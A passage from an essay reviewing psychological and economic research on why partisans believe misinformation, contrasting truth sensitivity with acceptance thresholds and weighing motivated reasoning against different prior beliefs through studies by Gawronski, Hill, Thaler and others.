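| Would you share it? (asked about truth first) | 0.15 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.48 |

When people judged truth, their sensitivity was almost the same for congenial and uncongenial news, but their thresholds were 0.80 apart. Someone with these averages would accept about 70% of true congenial headlines and 48% of false ones, but 38% of true uncongenial headlines and 20% of false ones. The other three experiments found the same large difference in thresholds.

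By the formula above, however, a modest difference in expectations would be enough to produce these thresholds. A reader who expected 53% of congenial headlines and 42% of uncongenial ones to be true, and who knew how little they could tell from the wording, would set about the same thresholds. Gawronski and colleagues describe the bias as large, and it is by the usual standards for psychological effects, but a small difference in beliefs can produce a large difference in thresholds when people have little other information.

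Truth had almost no effect on what people were willing to share. Those not asked about truth first said they would share about 39% of true congenial headlines and 37% of false ones, and about 12% of uncongenial headlines, whether true or false. People were more cautious about sharing headlines than about believing them, but this did not make them more selective about truth. Asking about truth first improved sensitivity slightly and reduced bias much more, from 0.88 to 0.48, mainly because people became more reluctant to share congenial headlines. Participants reported only what they would share, not what they actually shared, and few people on social media have to judge every story's truth before sharing it.

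Gawronski's group has since added a third quantity, the overall threshold, which describes how readily someone accepts news of any kind. Their review, *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026), treats low sensitivity, a low overall threshold and myside bias (the difference between the thresholds for uncongenial and congenial information) as separate reasons for believing falsehoods. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) measured all three in 274 Democrats and Republicans who judged 80 political headlines. Participants accepted only 46% of the true headlines and 28% of the false ones. Average sensitivity was 0.52, the overall threshold was 0.38 and the bias was 0.66, broadly in line with the 2023 results.

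Hubeny and colleagues also looked for traits related to bias. They measured 15, including self-esteem, narcissism, intellectual humility and the need to belong, and repeated the study with 222 people who judged claims about COVID-19 vaccines. More reflective and open-minded people had higher truth sensitivity in both studies, and people more prone to conspiracy beliefs had lower sensitivity. None of the traits was reliably related to bias across the two topics. Samples of this size could miss weak relationships, but the results don't support the idea that partisan bias is limited to a particular personality type.

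Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, found the same contrast between skill and threshold across 303 effect sizes from 67 papers, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. They worked mostly from average ratings, so they could not calculate d′ and c for every study. Instead, they measured discernment as the average rating of true news minus the average rating of false news. They also measured skepticism bias, which compares how far ratings of true news and of false news are from a perfect score. To show why both measures are needed, they describe two imaginary studies. People accept 50% of true news and 20% of false news in the first, and 80% and 50% in the second. Discernment is 30 points in both, but the first group mostly errs by doubting true news and the second by believing false news.

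People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. They also doubted true news somewhat more than they believed false news, a skepticism bias of 0.32. Pfänder and Altay had every individual answer from 42,074 participants, 80% of whom rated true news as more accurate than false news on average. These figures give little support to fears that the public can no longer tell truth from falsehood, at least for the kind of news that researchers choose to test.

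In 31 of the samples, researchers had varied whether the headlines suited the participants' politics. Political fit had no clear effect on discernment; the difference was 0.08 standard deviations and could have been zero. It had a large effect on skepticism, which was 0.78 higher for news that went against participants' politics. The pattern is similar for statements by politicians. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, a study whose plan the journal reviewed before the data came in, found that political fit changed people's general readiness to believe by about 0.66 and their ability to tell true from false by only about 0.08.

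In *When Politics Trumps Truth*, Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024) showed Americans headlines about Donald Trump, some real and some made up by the researchers, and asked how likely each was to be true on a scale from 1 to 5. In the larger of two samples, 862 supporters and opponents of Trump rated headlines that suited their politics 1.17 points higher than headlines that didn't, but rated real headlines only 0.51 points higher than fake ones. They rated fake headlines that suited their politics 0.65 points higher than real headlines that didn't. The researchers estimate that political fit had 2.2 times the effect of truth.

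This ratio of 2.2 depends heavily on which fake headlines the researchers used. Half were outlandish and half were more believable. In the smaller sample, people rated real headlines 0.84 points above the outlandish fakes but only 0.14 points above the believable ones, while political fit made a difference of 1.10 points overall. With only believable fakes, political fit would have seemed to matter about eight times as much as truth, and with only outlandish ones it would have seemed to matter only slightly more. The experiment therefore shows that partisanship can outweigh truth when fakes are reasonably convincing, but the 2.2 ratio would not apply to other news.

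Schwalbe and colleagues reanalysed their data with signal detection and found that partisans' threshold for believing a headline was about 0.7 lower for congenial headlines than for uncongenial ones. Their sensitivity to whether a headline was true was only about 0.1 higher for congenial headlines. So partisans in this study were, if anything, slightly better at spotting fakes that suited them, but they still believed more of these fakes because their threshold was so much lower.

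### Too little thought or too much loyalty

In *Lazy, not biased* (2019), the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that people fall for false news mainly because they don't think about it enough. If they are right, people who skim headlines and rely on first impressions should accept some false stories and reject some true ones, whichever party the stories favour. People who reflect more should be better at telling true news from false, whether or not it suits their party.

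Pennycook and Rand argue that if people used their reasoning to protect their party, they would be worse at telling true news from false when the news is congenial. The evidence shows no such deficit. If partisans are just more likely to believe congenial news, Pennycook and Rand point out that this could come from Bayesian updating on different prior beliefs.

Much of the argument concerns two different signal detection measures. The claim that people fail to reflect is about d′ (truth sensitivity), and the claim that they favour their own side is about the difference in c (the threshold). Both claims can be true of the same person. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues reanalysed Pennycook and Rand's data in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* and found support for both. People who scored higher on a test of reflection had higher truth sensitivity,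 and participants had much lower thresholds for congenial news. In their second experiment, Gawronski and colleagues found that giving people time to think, instead of seven seconds per headline, raised sensitivity slightly and did not detectably change the bias.

Gawronski and colleagues measured each participant's sensitivity and bias on half of the headlines, then used both to predict which false headlines the person would believe in the other half. Bias was a much better predictor. In the combined data, its standardised coefficient for congenial falsehoods was about 0.4, while the coefficient for sensitivity was below 0.1 in absolute value. Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues (2022) used a different approach in *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes* and also concluded that myside bias and partisanship explain susceptibility better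 than analytical thinking does.

The comparison is weaker evidence for the importance of bias than it seems, because Gawronski and colleagues predicted belief in congenial and uncongenial falsehoods separately. A biased person believes more congenial falsehoods and fewer uncongenial ones, so the two effects largely cancel in a balanced set of headlines. Bias is therefore a better predictor of which falsehoods someone will believe than of how many. Hubeny and colleagues also included the overall threshold as a predictor, and it predicted belief in falsehoods more strongly than bias did in all four of their analyses. Sensitivity was a stronger predictor there than in the 2023 data. Improving sensitivity and general caution is a reasonable way to reduce the total number of false beliefs, but bias deserves more attention if the aim is to get the two parties to agree on the facts.

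However, greater caution can also make people doubt true news. *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, by Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, gives the example of online games that teach people the tricks of manipulators. The games make people believe less misinformation, but a reanalysis suggests that they raise the overall threshold for believing news without making people better at telling true news from false. Players may therefore have become more doubtful of true news too. The original studies also didn't vary whether the news was congenial to players' politics, so nobody knows whether the games reduce or increase partisan bias.

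None of this explains why the thresholds differ. In their third experiment, with 751 people, Gawronski and colleagues tried to test whether people reject uncongenial news because it threatens their sense of who they are or because they are sure of their existing beliefs. Before judging headlines, half of the participants wrote about why their most important personal value mattered to them, and the other half wrote about a time they had failed to live up to it. Those who wrote about a failure should have been more biased if the cause was threat, and those who wrote about why their value mattered should have been more biased if it was confidence, since that exercise makes people more confident.

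The writing task changed how participants felt about themselves and how confident they were, but the bias was almost exactly the same in both groups. The researchers checked whether the two effects had cancelled each other out. Among people judging truth, those more confident in their views were more biased, while the evidence on self-esteem was inconclusive. The first experiment had a similar result. Participants who rated themselves more highly at recognising made-up news were better at it but also more biased, and 77% of participants considered themselves better than average.

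Confidence also predicted bias in the data from Schwalbe and colleagues, where the best predictor was how strongly people believed their own side was more objective than the other. These findings are all correlations, and they fit more than one explanation. Confidence may make people dismiss contrary news, as the Bayesian explanation implies, or people who want their side to be right may come to think of it as objective.

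### Doubting what is true

*Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* (Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, 2024) argues that people are much more prone to doubt true stories that contradict their beliefs than to believe false ones that support them. It therefore considers belief in false stories, the main public worry about misinformation, the smaller problem. For example, a person with the average thresholds from the 2023 experiment would reject 62% of true stories that contradict their beliefs and accept 48% of false stories that support them. Schwalbe and colleagues also found that political fit affected ratings of real headlines (1.27 points) more than ratings of fake ones (1.07 points).

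Because most news is true, doubting true stories could cause more mistakes in daily life than believing false ones, even if the two error rates were the same. The reader in the worked example rejects 40% of uncongenial truths and accepts 40% of congenial falsehoods. Suppose this person reads 100 stories, 90 true and 10 false, and half of each kind are congenial. The reader rejects 18 of the 45 uncongenial truths and believes 2 of the 5 congenial falsehoods. An experiment with equal numbers of true and false headlines would make the two problems look equally large, although rejecting truths causes nine times as many errors in this case.

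The ratio changes if people mostly see news from their own side. If 90 of the same 100 stories were congenial, including 9 of the 10 false ones, the reader would see only 9 true uncongenial stories and would reject between 3 and 4 of them. The reader would also believe between 3 and 4 of the 9 false congenial stories, so the two errors would be equally common. The argument that doubt is the bigger problem therefore depends on people regularly seeing true stories they dislike. It also counts every mistake equally, though believing one false story about a medicine could do more harm than doubting a dozen true ones about Congress.

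Pfänder and Altay conclude that people are excessively sceptical of uncongenial news but not excessively gullible about congenial news. Their estimate for uncongenial news was 0.58, in the direction of scepticism. For congenial news it was −0.20, slightly in the direction of credulity, but the uncertainty interval included zero.

I would put less weight on this conclusion than on the difference between the two numbers. Whether readers seem too trusting or too doubtful depends on how plausible the headlines are. Most of the studies took their false news from fact-checking websites. Three American studies, with 10,170 participants, instead collected headlines automatically as outlets published them. Participants in these studies were worse than the overall average at telling true news from false, and they were too credulous. Format also matters, since studies that showed headlines with pictures,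 as on Facebook, found more skepticism than those that showed only text. Pfänder and Altay suggest that future studies include politically neutral news as a baseline for judging whether partisans trust their own side too much or the other side too little.

### Left and right

Whether conservatives or liberals are worse at judging political information is one of the most disputed questions in this field. One side may hold more false beliefs than the other for several reasons. It may be more biased, meaning that its thresholds for accepting congenial and uncongenial news are further apart. It may have lower truth sensitivity. Or both sides may judge news in the same way, but more of the false stories in circulation favour one of them.

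When true headlines mostly favour one party and false ones mostly favour the other, the parties' supporters can easily seem to differ in their ability to judge news even if they don't. Suppose Democrats and Republicans all have the hit and false-alarm rates from the worked example, and researchers test them on ten true and ten false headlines. Eight of the true headlines favour Democrats and eight of the false ones favour Republicans.

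| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines accepted | 80% | 65% |
| False headlines accepted | 20% | 35% |
| Apparent truth sensitivity, d′ | 1.68 | 0.77 |

Republicans appear to have less than half the truth sensitivity of Democrats, even though the two groups are equally skilled and equally biased. If the partisan slant of the headlines were reversed, Democrats would appear to have the lower sensitivity, by the same amount. Researchers can avoid this error by calculating sensitivity (d′) separately for pro-Democratic and pro-Republican headlines, which here would give 1.29 for both groups.

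The largest comparison of bias in liberals and conservatives is still the meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues, which combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. Participants typically evaluated the same piece of information, such as a scientific study, in versions that differed only in which side they favoured. Both liberals and conservatives rated the information more highly when it favoured their side, and the average effects were almost equal, with correlations of 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. These experiments measure something like the difference in thresholds. Most of them don't measure truth sensitivity, because the information could not be scored as true or false.

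Jonathan Baron and John Jost disputed the conclusion in a reply called *False Equivalence*. They argued that the 51 experiments mostly used topics and materials chosen for other purposes, in ways that made differences between left and right less likely to appear. They also argued that favouring information that fits one's beliefs is not necessarily irrational, and that it makes little sense to speak of bias without a standard of accuracy. In their view, other research on how people think suggests that careful reasoning is more common among liberals.

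The second objection is strong, but it does not show that conservatives are more biased. If prior beliefs can explain the effect, they can explain it on both sides, and the experiments are then weak evidence of irrationality on either side. The first objection is harder to assess. Researchers who look for topics on which both sides have strong feelings will find bias on both sides, and may miss topics where only one side is biased. But there is no agreed list of political topics from which to draw a fair sample.

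Studies with true and false news provide the standard of accuracy that Baron and Jost asked for, and several have found that the right does worse. In *Conservatives' Susceptibility to Political Misperceptions* (2021), R. Kelly Garrett and Robert Bond surveyed the same Americans 12 times over six months about stories that had attracted a lot of attention on social media. Conservatives had lower truth sensitivity than liberals. This was partly because the most widely shared falsehoods tended to favour conservatives and the most widely shared truths tended to favour liberals, as in the table above, but that did not explain the whole difference. In 2023, Mitch Dobbs and colleagues also found that Democrats were better than Republicans at telling true headlines from false ones, though no better at knowing when their own answers were right.

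Social media data also suggest an asymmetry, but are harder to interpret. Nikolov, Flammini and Menczer (2021), in *Right and left, partisanship predicts (asymmetric) vulnerability to misinformation*, measured the share of links that led to low-quality sites for each of more than 15,000 Twitter accounts in June 2017. This share rose with partisanship on both sides, with a correlation of 0.69 on the right and 0.64 on the left.

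Those similar correlations probably understate the overall difference in behaviour. The researchers kept only accounts that had shared at least one low-quality link, which removed 30% of active left-leaning users but only 5% of right-leaning ones. On the other hand, the list of low-quality sites came from human judges who may have been biased. Sharing a link is also weak evidence of believing it, since truth had little effect on what people chose to share in the experiments by Gawronski and colleagues. The Twitter data also don't separate what users were willing to share from what they happened to see.

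Schwalbe and colleagues found no consistent difference between Trump's supporters and opponents in how far a headline's political fit outweighed its truth in their ratings. In the larger sample, the effect was 0.46 standard deviations for both groups. In the smaller one, it was 0.37 for supporters and 0.52 for opponents. Among people with equally strong views, Trump's supporters seemed somewhat more biased across a range of measures, including their choice of media, though not on every measure in both samples. Headlines about one unusually divisive politician are also a narrow basis for a claim about left and right.

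Groups can differ in truth sensitivity on one topic without differing on others. *Susceptibility to Misinformation about COVID-19 Vaccines* (2024) reports three experiments with 961 people in the United States and Britain. How well participants told true claims about the vaccines from false ones depended on their attitudes towards the vaccines. Participants were also strongly biased in favour of claims that suited their views. A group that does badly on vaccines might do well on nuclear power, so an overall judgement of either party depends on which topics are tested.

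### How the choice of headlines shapes the result

Most researchers try to avoid an unequal supply of headlines by using the same number for each side. Gawronski and colleagues collected true headlines from mainstream outlets and false ones from fact-checking websites, then asked liberals and conservatives how partisan and how familiar each one was. They kept only headlines that both groups saw as clearly favouring the same party. In the first round, 32 false pro-Republican headlines met this standard but only 19 false pro-Democratic ones did. In a later round, the figures were 19 and 7. They cut the first set to 15 of each, matching the two sides for familiarity, and used the later headlines to replace outdated ones.

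This is a sensible way to measure bias, since it gives each side equal opportunities to make mistakes. But it removes any imbalance in the actual news, so the results cannot show which party's voters hold more false beliefs. The surplus of pro-Republican falsehoods may reflect such an imbalance, but it may also reflect which claims the fact-checkers chose to investigate or which stories were partisan enough to pass the screening.

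Equal numbers of headlines do not guarantee equal difficulty either. In the smaller sample of Schwalbe and colleagues, people gave believable fake headlines an average rating of 2.80 and outlandish ones 2.11. If a researcher used believable falsehoods that favour Republicans and outlandish ones that favour Democrats, Republicans would believe more of the falsehoods that suited them and would seem more gullible. The opposite choice could hide a real difference. Matching headlines for familiarity only partly solves this, because a headline that nobody has seen can be either believable or absurd.

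Real and fake headlines can also differ in subject. All of the real headlines that Schwalbe and colleagues used concerned Trump's policies and performance as president, while nine of the twelve fake ones concerned his character. If partisans disagree more about his record than about his character, that alone would make their bias differ between real and fake news. When the researchers compared the two subjects among the fake headlines, they found more bias on headlines about performance in one sample but no clear difference in the other.

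Current evidence suggests that American liberals and conservatives are about equally inclined to favour information that suits their politics. There is reasonably good evidence that conservatives have been less able to tell true political news from false in recent years, but part of that difference comes from the stories in circulation, and its size depends on which stories researchers pick. A better test would sample headlines as people encounter them and report how often each party's supporters believe true headlines and how often they believe false ones, separately for news that favours each side.

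## Motivated reasoning or different prior beliefs

Partisans are quicker to doubt true headlines they dislike than true ones that suit them. The cause may be motivated reasoning, in which people process information to reach the conclusion they want. Or partisans may sincerely expect the unwelcome headlines to be false, given what they already believe and whom they trust. Druckman and McGrath argue that most research on climate opinion cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Tappin, Pennycook and Rand make a similar criticism of the standard experiments on political reasoning.

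### Why distrust can look like loyalty

People with what Druckman and McGrath call an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer, either to keep an existing belief or to protect their standing in a group. Two climate sceptics might both reject a scientific report on warming and accept a newspaper article that calls warming a hoax. One does so because they have long distrusted scientists and trust the newspaper, and the other because the article agrees with what they already believe and the report does not. Both end up with the same beliefs, so researchers could not tell from a survey which of them had a directional goal.

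Real data have the same problem. Bolsen and Druckman told people that scientists agree about human-caused climate change. The message raised belief among Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but knowledgeable Republicans' beliefs did not change. They may have used their knowledge to argue against an unwelcome message, or they may have trusted climate scientists less to begin with.

Having the same source report the opposite result doesn't settle the matter either. The Republican in the earlier example gives a probability of 0.30 to a warmer decade and moves only to 0.34 after seeing a graph that warrants a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose the source now predicts no warming. If this reader discounts only bad news, they give the good news its full weight, a ratio of 1/2, and their belief falls to 0.18. But the reader may instead just want the truth and suspect the source of alarmism,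 thinking it would predict warming with probability 0.9 if warming were coming and 0.74 if it were not. For them, a prediction of warming has a ratio of only 1.2, while a prediction of no warming has a ratio of 0.1/0.26, or 0.38, and lowers their belief to 0.14. The suspicious reader, who has no preferred answer, therefore responds even more unevenly than the reader who discounts bad news.

The difference matters to anyone trying to persuade these readers. A suspicious reader needs a source they find credible, but a better source won't help much with a reader who judges evidence by its conclusion. A communicator would have to change what that reader wants or make the conclusion less threatening. Druckman and McGrath describe work by Kahan and colleagues in which supporters of free markets found climate evidence more credible when it was presented with geoengineering, a solution that suited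 their values. The solution has no bearing on whether the evidence is sound, which suggests a directional goal. But people may also reasonably trust a messenger more when the messenger seems to share their values.

Druckman and McGrath want evidence that a person has a directional goal and that the goal changes how they treat information. The most direct way to get it is to vary people's goals at random. Bolsen and colleagues did this with a 2007 American energy law. Some participants learned that Democrats or Republicans had endorsed it. Some expected to justify their party affiliation, some their position on the law, and the rest got no such instruction. Those who expected to justify their position ignored the endorsements. The others supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did. This is fairly good evidence that goals matter, although asking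 people to justify their party may simply encourage them to cheer for it.

Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, varied what was at stake instead. They gave one group a fact relevant to a political value judgement and asked for their view. They asked another group, hypothetically, what their view would be if the same fact were true. People changed their views less in response to the real fact, especially if it was unfavourable to their side, which would make sense if a hypothetical poses no threat. But the second group had to assume the fact was true, while the first was free to doubt it, so distrust could also produce this result.

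### Signals of known reliability

Hill (2017) points out in *Learning Together Slowly* that any change of belief can be made to fit Bayes' rule if nobody knows how informative the person thought the evidence was. He therefore fixed how informative the evidence was. He recruited 990 Americans online and had them judge statements such as that the federal debt more than doubled under Ronald Reagan, or that median household income fell by more than 4% between 2009 and 2012, under Barack Obama. A computer then gave them four signals, each either "true" or "false", about the statement. They knew that each signal had a three in four chance of being right, so "true" had a likelihood ratio of 3 and "false" a ratio of 1/3.

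Participants gave a probability at the start and after each signal, and could win ten cents each time. The payment rule rewarded honesty. The computer drew a random number from 0 to 100. If someone had stated 70% and the number was below 70, they won if the statement was true. If the number was above 70, they entered a lottery with that percentage chance of winning. People who overstated their confidence would sometimes bet on the statement when the lottery offered better odds, and people who understated it would sometimes enter the lottery when the statement offered better odds.

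Hill then estimated how far a signal moved people's log odds, as a share of the movement Bayes' rule required. The last column below shows the belief each share would produce in someone who was at 50% before a "true" signal.

| Type of signal | Share of the Bayesian response | New belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect Bayesian | 1.00 | 75% |
| All signals | 0.73 | 69% |
| Agrees with the person's first belief | 1.06 | 76% |
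| Contradicts the person's first belief | 0.59 | 66% |

People followed the evidence, though cautiously, and more cautiously when it contradicted them. On all six political statements, the average Democrat and the average Republican both moved towards the truth and the gap between them shrank, from an average of 8.4 percentage points before any signals to 2.8 after four. On the statement about Obama and household income, Democrats went from 50% to 70% and Republicans from 63% to 74%.

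Participants generally responded more to signals that suited their party, but opposing signals did not turn them against the evidence. In one case, Republicans moved slightly the wrong way after signals that incomes had fallen less quickly under Obama, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no movement. After accounting for their initial beliefs, Democrats and Republicans were no more biased than independents. However, liberals and conservatives were more biased than moderates, and people who voted in primaries were more biased than those who did not.

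Most of the bias seems to come from people's attachment to their first guess, whatever the topic. In a second experiment, 395 people judged political statements and also a statement about the length of the day in Doha, in which presumably none of them had a stake. On the Doha statement, they still responded more to signals that agreed with their first guess, by 0.31 of the Bayesian response. The difference was 0.44 for political statements, but chance could explain why it was larger.

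Noisy answers could also explain part of why people seem to respond more to signals that agree with their earlier beliefs. In Hill's model, people's previous answers had only about 0.6 of the weight that Bayes' rule requires, as one would expect if those answers measured their beliefs imprecisely. The model's estimate of a signal's effect may then include some of the effect of the earlier belief, making the signal look stronger than it was when the two agree and weaker when they conflict.

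The design removes almost all distrust of the source, because the signals come from a computer with no political leaning and a stated error rate. Under these conditions, two-thirds of the partisan gap disappeared after four signals. This suggests that distrust is a major reason partisans disagree outside the laboratory, but the experiment cannot prove it, because it also removed arguments, party spokespeople and the freedom to ignore the news. The small payments may also have made people more careful. Some of the caution that Hill measured may have come from participants doubting that the computer was right three times in four.

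### A message that should change nothing

Hill compared evidence that agreed with people's beliefs to evidence that did not. People usually believe what suits them, so it is hard to tell whether they were protecting what they already believed or what they wanted to be true. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) separates the two by tailoring each message to what the person already believed.

For one question, participants read that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Obama took office, and were asked for the figure in 2016. They gave a median estimate, a number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the answer was either greater or less than their estimate. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong, and participants judged how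 likely it was to be from True News. For Republicans, "greater" was the congenial message because it made crime under Obama look worse.

A Bayesian learns nothing about the source from either message. Call the true answer θ and the person's median m. True News says "greater" only when θ is above m, and Fake News says it only when θ is below m. Because m is the median, the person thinks these cases equally likely:

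P("greater" | True News) = P(θ > m) = 1/2

P("greater" | Fake News) = P(θ < m) = 1/2

The likelihood ratio is 1, so someone who thought the two sources equally likely before reading the message should still think so afterwards. The same is true of a "less" message. Strong opinions don't change this, because the median already reflects them. A Republican who is convinced that crime soared will name a high number, and then has no more reason to believe "greater" than "less". The result also holds for people who generally update too little, since there is nothing to update on, and for people who misunderstand the instructions and think that Fake News sends messages at random.

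Thaler represents motivated reasoning as an extra term in Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × motive factor

The likelihood ratio is 1, so if people reported their medians correctly, a consistent difference in trust between congenial and uncongenial messages must come from the motive factor.

Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018. Of the 1,300 Americans who finished it, 987 passed the attention checks, and the main analysis used the 897 who preferred one party (627 Democrats and 270 Republicans). They rated congenial messages 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than uncongenial ones, with a standard error of 0.6. They trusted congenial messages about 4 points more than messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, and uncongenial ones about 5 points less. The gap between congenial and uncongenial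 messages grew with partisanship, from an estimated 4 points among people who barely preferred one party to 14 among those who rated the two as far apart as possible. It appeared on eight of the nine political topics, including climate change, where the question concerned scientific consensus. A replication a year later, with the analysis planned in advance, confirmed the main results.

On political topics, people even trusted Fake News more than True News, by 6 points. Their errors tended to lie on their own party's side, so true messages were unwelcome and false ones placed the answer even further to that side. The half of participants who could revise their estimates were more likely to follow welcome messages than unwelcome ones. They were also more likely to follow a message that moved them away from the average guess than one that moved them towards it. Uninformative messages thus pushed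 people further apart.

The average rating was 57%, so congenial messages received about 62% and uncongenial ones about 53%. In Thaler's equation, this is a motive factor of about 1.2, which raises the odds for congenial messages and lowers them for uncongenial ones. This influence is much weaker than that of one of Hill's signals, which had a ratio of 3.

### Were the stated medians true medians?

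The derivation depends on people reporting their medians correctly, and the result is sensitive to small errors. Suppose a Republican reports a median but believes the answer is higher with probability q, slightly above one half. If the two sources seem equally likely in advance, a Bayesian should rate the chance of True News at q after a "greater" message and 1 − q after a "less" message. The difference, 2q − 1, is 9 percentage points when q is 0.545. The whole effect could therefore arise without motivated reasoning if participants' guesses left 54.5% of the probability on their own party's side.

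Errors in people's guesses could explain the data only if partisans consistently named numbers less partisan than their real beliefs. They might, for example, start from the 2008 murder rate in the question and not adjust far enough. Random mistakes would cancel out, and people who exaggerated their guesses to support their party would produce the opposite result, because q would then be below one half.

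Thaler tested several versions of this worry. Some people may have reported an average instead of a median, which matters if their beliefs are lopsided. But the effect was about the same for the roughly one-third of guesses that fell exactly halfway between the upper and lower bounds people gave. There is also no sign that people misreported on purpose to make the later question easier, because they scored about the same in the opening round, before they knew that messages were coming. If people had a general habit of moving their guesses towards the middle, they should have trusted error-reinforcing messages on neutral topics too, and they did not.

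Thaler concedes that people may think a little longer about a political question when they see the message and arrive at a more partisan view than they first gave. Participants spent about 15 seconds on congenial and uncongenial messages alike, so they did not dwell on the congenial ones. They could still have thought further in ways that favoured their party, whichever message they saw. The assumption about medians is plausible and has held up under reasonable checks, but a small error would be enough to undermine it.

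### Teams chosen at random

Democrats and Republicans have spent years reading different things, so comparing them mixes the effects of loyalty and prior knowledge. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, avoided this by randomly assigning people new identities. Across two experiments, 1,411 American adults judged statements that suited or did not suit their new identity. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes an experiment in which more than 600 of them took a fake personality test that supposedly placed them in Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece".

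Participants had lower acceptance thresholds for statements that suited their team, although the teams did not differ in what they knew beforehand. A team identity only a few minutes old was enough to shift their thresholds. If thresholds depended only on how many favourable statements people expected to be true, the two teams should have had the same ones.

This is the cleanest evidence that wanting something to be true can shift the threshold, because random assignment removes the usual explanation that people held different prior beliefs. It is weaker evidence of how the shift happens. Belonging to Team Spain might make people hold favourable claims to a lower standard, or it might bring favourable facts about Spain to mind more easily. Both would be effects of identity, but they could need different remedies.

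The experiment also doesn't measure how much of the gap between real Democrats and Republicans comes from identity. Real partisans care more about their party than participants cared about Team Greece, so identity could have a larger effect on them. They also differ in what they know and expect, differences the experiment deliberately excluded. So we can't simply subtract the shift between invented teams from the political gap to find out how much knowledge contributes.

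Participants may also not have believed their answers. Few people have a firm view on Spanish and Greek Nobel prizes, and they lose nothing by giving their own team the benefit of the doubt. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected, or treated the task as a game. Druckman and McGrath use the term "motivated responding" for giving an answer one doesn't believe in order to serve another purpose, such as supporting a party. Such answers would lower the measured threshold just as a sincere bias would.

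When people give partisan answers about unfamiliar claims, they seem to be stating beliefs, not just expressing support for their side. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) had 1,344 American liberals and conservatives judge 20 politically sensitive statements. They argue that people who have no idea whether a claim is true form a sincere belief that fits their ideology, and they found that such beliefs resisted rewards for accuracy. The study does not show whether those beliefs come from loyalty or from a reasonable guess based on what people already thought.

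### Arguing may matter more than party

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, changed the order of information to test whether seeing a party label is enough to bias judgement. Under Bayes' rule, someone who sees a party endorsement and an argument should end up with the same belief whichever comes first, even if the endorsement affects how they read the argument. Motivated reasoning could make the order matter, because a person who already knows that their party supports a policy may dismiss an argument against it, whereas a person who doesn't yet know has no such motive.

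In their first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real ballot proposals. Each proposal had supporters in both parties, so the researchers could show participants a random selection of genuine endorsements from either their own party or the other one. Participants also read a reason for or against each proposal. Endorsements from their own party raised support by about 12 percentage points compared with endorsements from the other party. A favourable reason raised support by about 5 points compared with an unfavourable one. Participants also rated reasons that fitted their initial opinion about 10 points more persuasive on a scale from 0 to 100.

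People may have followed their party because they sincerely thought that it tends to support good policies, although researchers have often taken such patterns as signs of motivated reasoning. Showing the endorsement first made no detectable difference to its effect, which was 0.8 points smaller in that order, and the data rule out an increase of more than about one point. People also did not remember congenial reasons better after seeing the endorsement.

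This null result is less decisive than the narrow range suggests. Participants read only one reason for each proposal, and reasons had little influence overall. Even if people who knew the endorsement had dismissed every reason that conflicted with it and accepted every reason that fitted it, the order effect would have been only about 2.5 points. The study can therefore rule out that people dismissed all the conflicting reasons, but they could still have dismissed up to roughly two in five. The test would also miss people who revise their view of an argument once they learn which party it helps, and those who put too much faith in their own party's endorsements.

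In the second study, another 1,500 people had to argue for or against a proposal, with a bonus if the researchers judged their case more persuasive than another participant's. The researchers chose each person's side at random and left out party endorsements. Everyone read four pieces of information, but some learned their side before reading and others afterwards. Arguing for the proposal instead of against it raised support by 11.8 points among those who knew their side beforehand, compared with 7.1 points among those who learned it afterwards.

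About half of the extra 4.7 points built up during reading, as people who already knew their side gave more weight to information that supported it. They were also more likely to use supporting information in their argument than people who learned their side later. The researchers added both analyses after seeing the data, and their planned test of memory found no clear effect. The test of the order effect itself was planned, and that effect is strong.

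Little and Nunnari conclude that the situation matters more than the person, and that politicians and activists, who argue all the time, may be more prone to motivated reasoning than voters. The comparison between the studies is not quite even, because the second gave people four pieces of information to filter and the first gave them only one. The proposals were also obscure enough to attract support from both parties, so the null result may not apply to abortion or climate change. Thaler's participants showed a bias without arguing with anyone, although each political question began with the two sides' views, which may have made participants more inclined to argue.

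### Choosing between explanations

Climate graphs and news stories often have more than one plausible explanation. Someone looking at Arctic sea ice in 2013 could treat the upturn as noise around a decline or as the start of a recovery. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, studied this kind of choice in a nonpolitical laboratory experiment.

Participants knew that a computer had picked one of two carts at random. Each cart held an urn X and an urn Y, with different mixtures of purple and orange balls. The computer drew a ball from one of the urns, and participants saw its colour and judged how likely it was to have come from an urn X. The carts stand for rival explanations of the same evidence. In one set of rounds, participants' pay did not depend on which urn the computer had picked. In the other, they earned more if it was urn X, which gave them a reason to hope for X.

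Suppose that in cart A, 50% of the balls in urn X and 90% of those in urn Y are purple, while in cart B the figures are 70% and 30%. All four urns are equally likely, and the ball drawn is purple. Someone who uses Bayes' rule weighs both carts and gives urn X a probability of 0.50. Someone who considers only the cart that fits best will choose A, because 70% of all its balls are purple, compared with 50% in B. This person will give urn X a probability of 0.36. If hoping for urn X leads them to choose cart B instead, their answer rises to 0.70. The same hope can only slightly change the answer of someone who weighs both carts.

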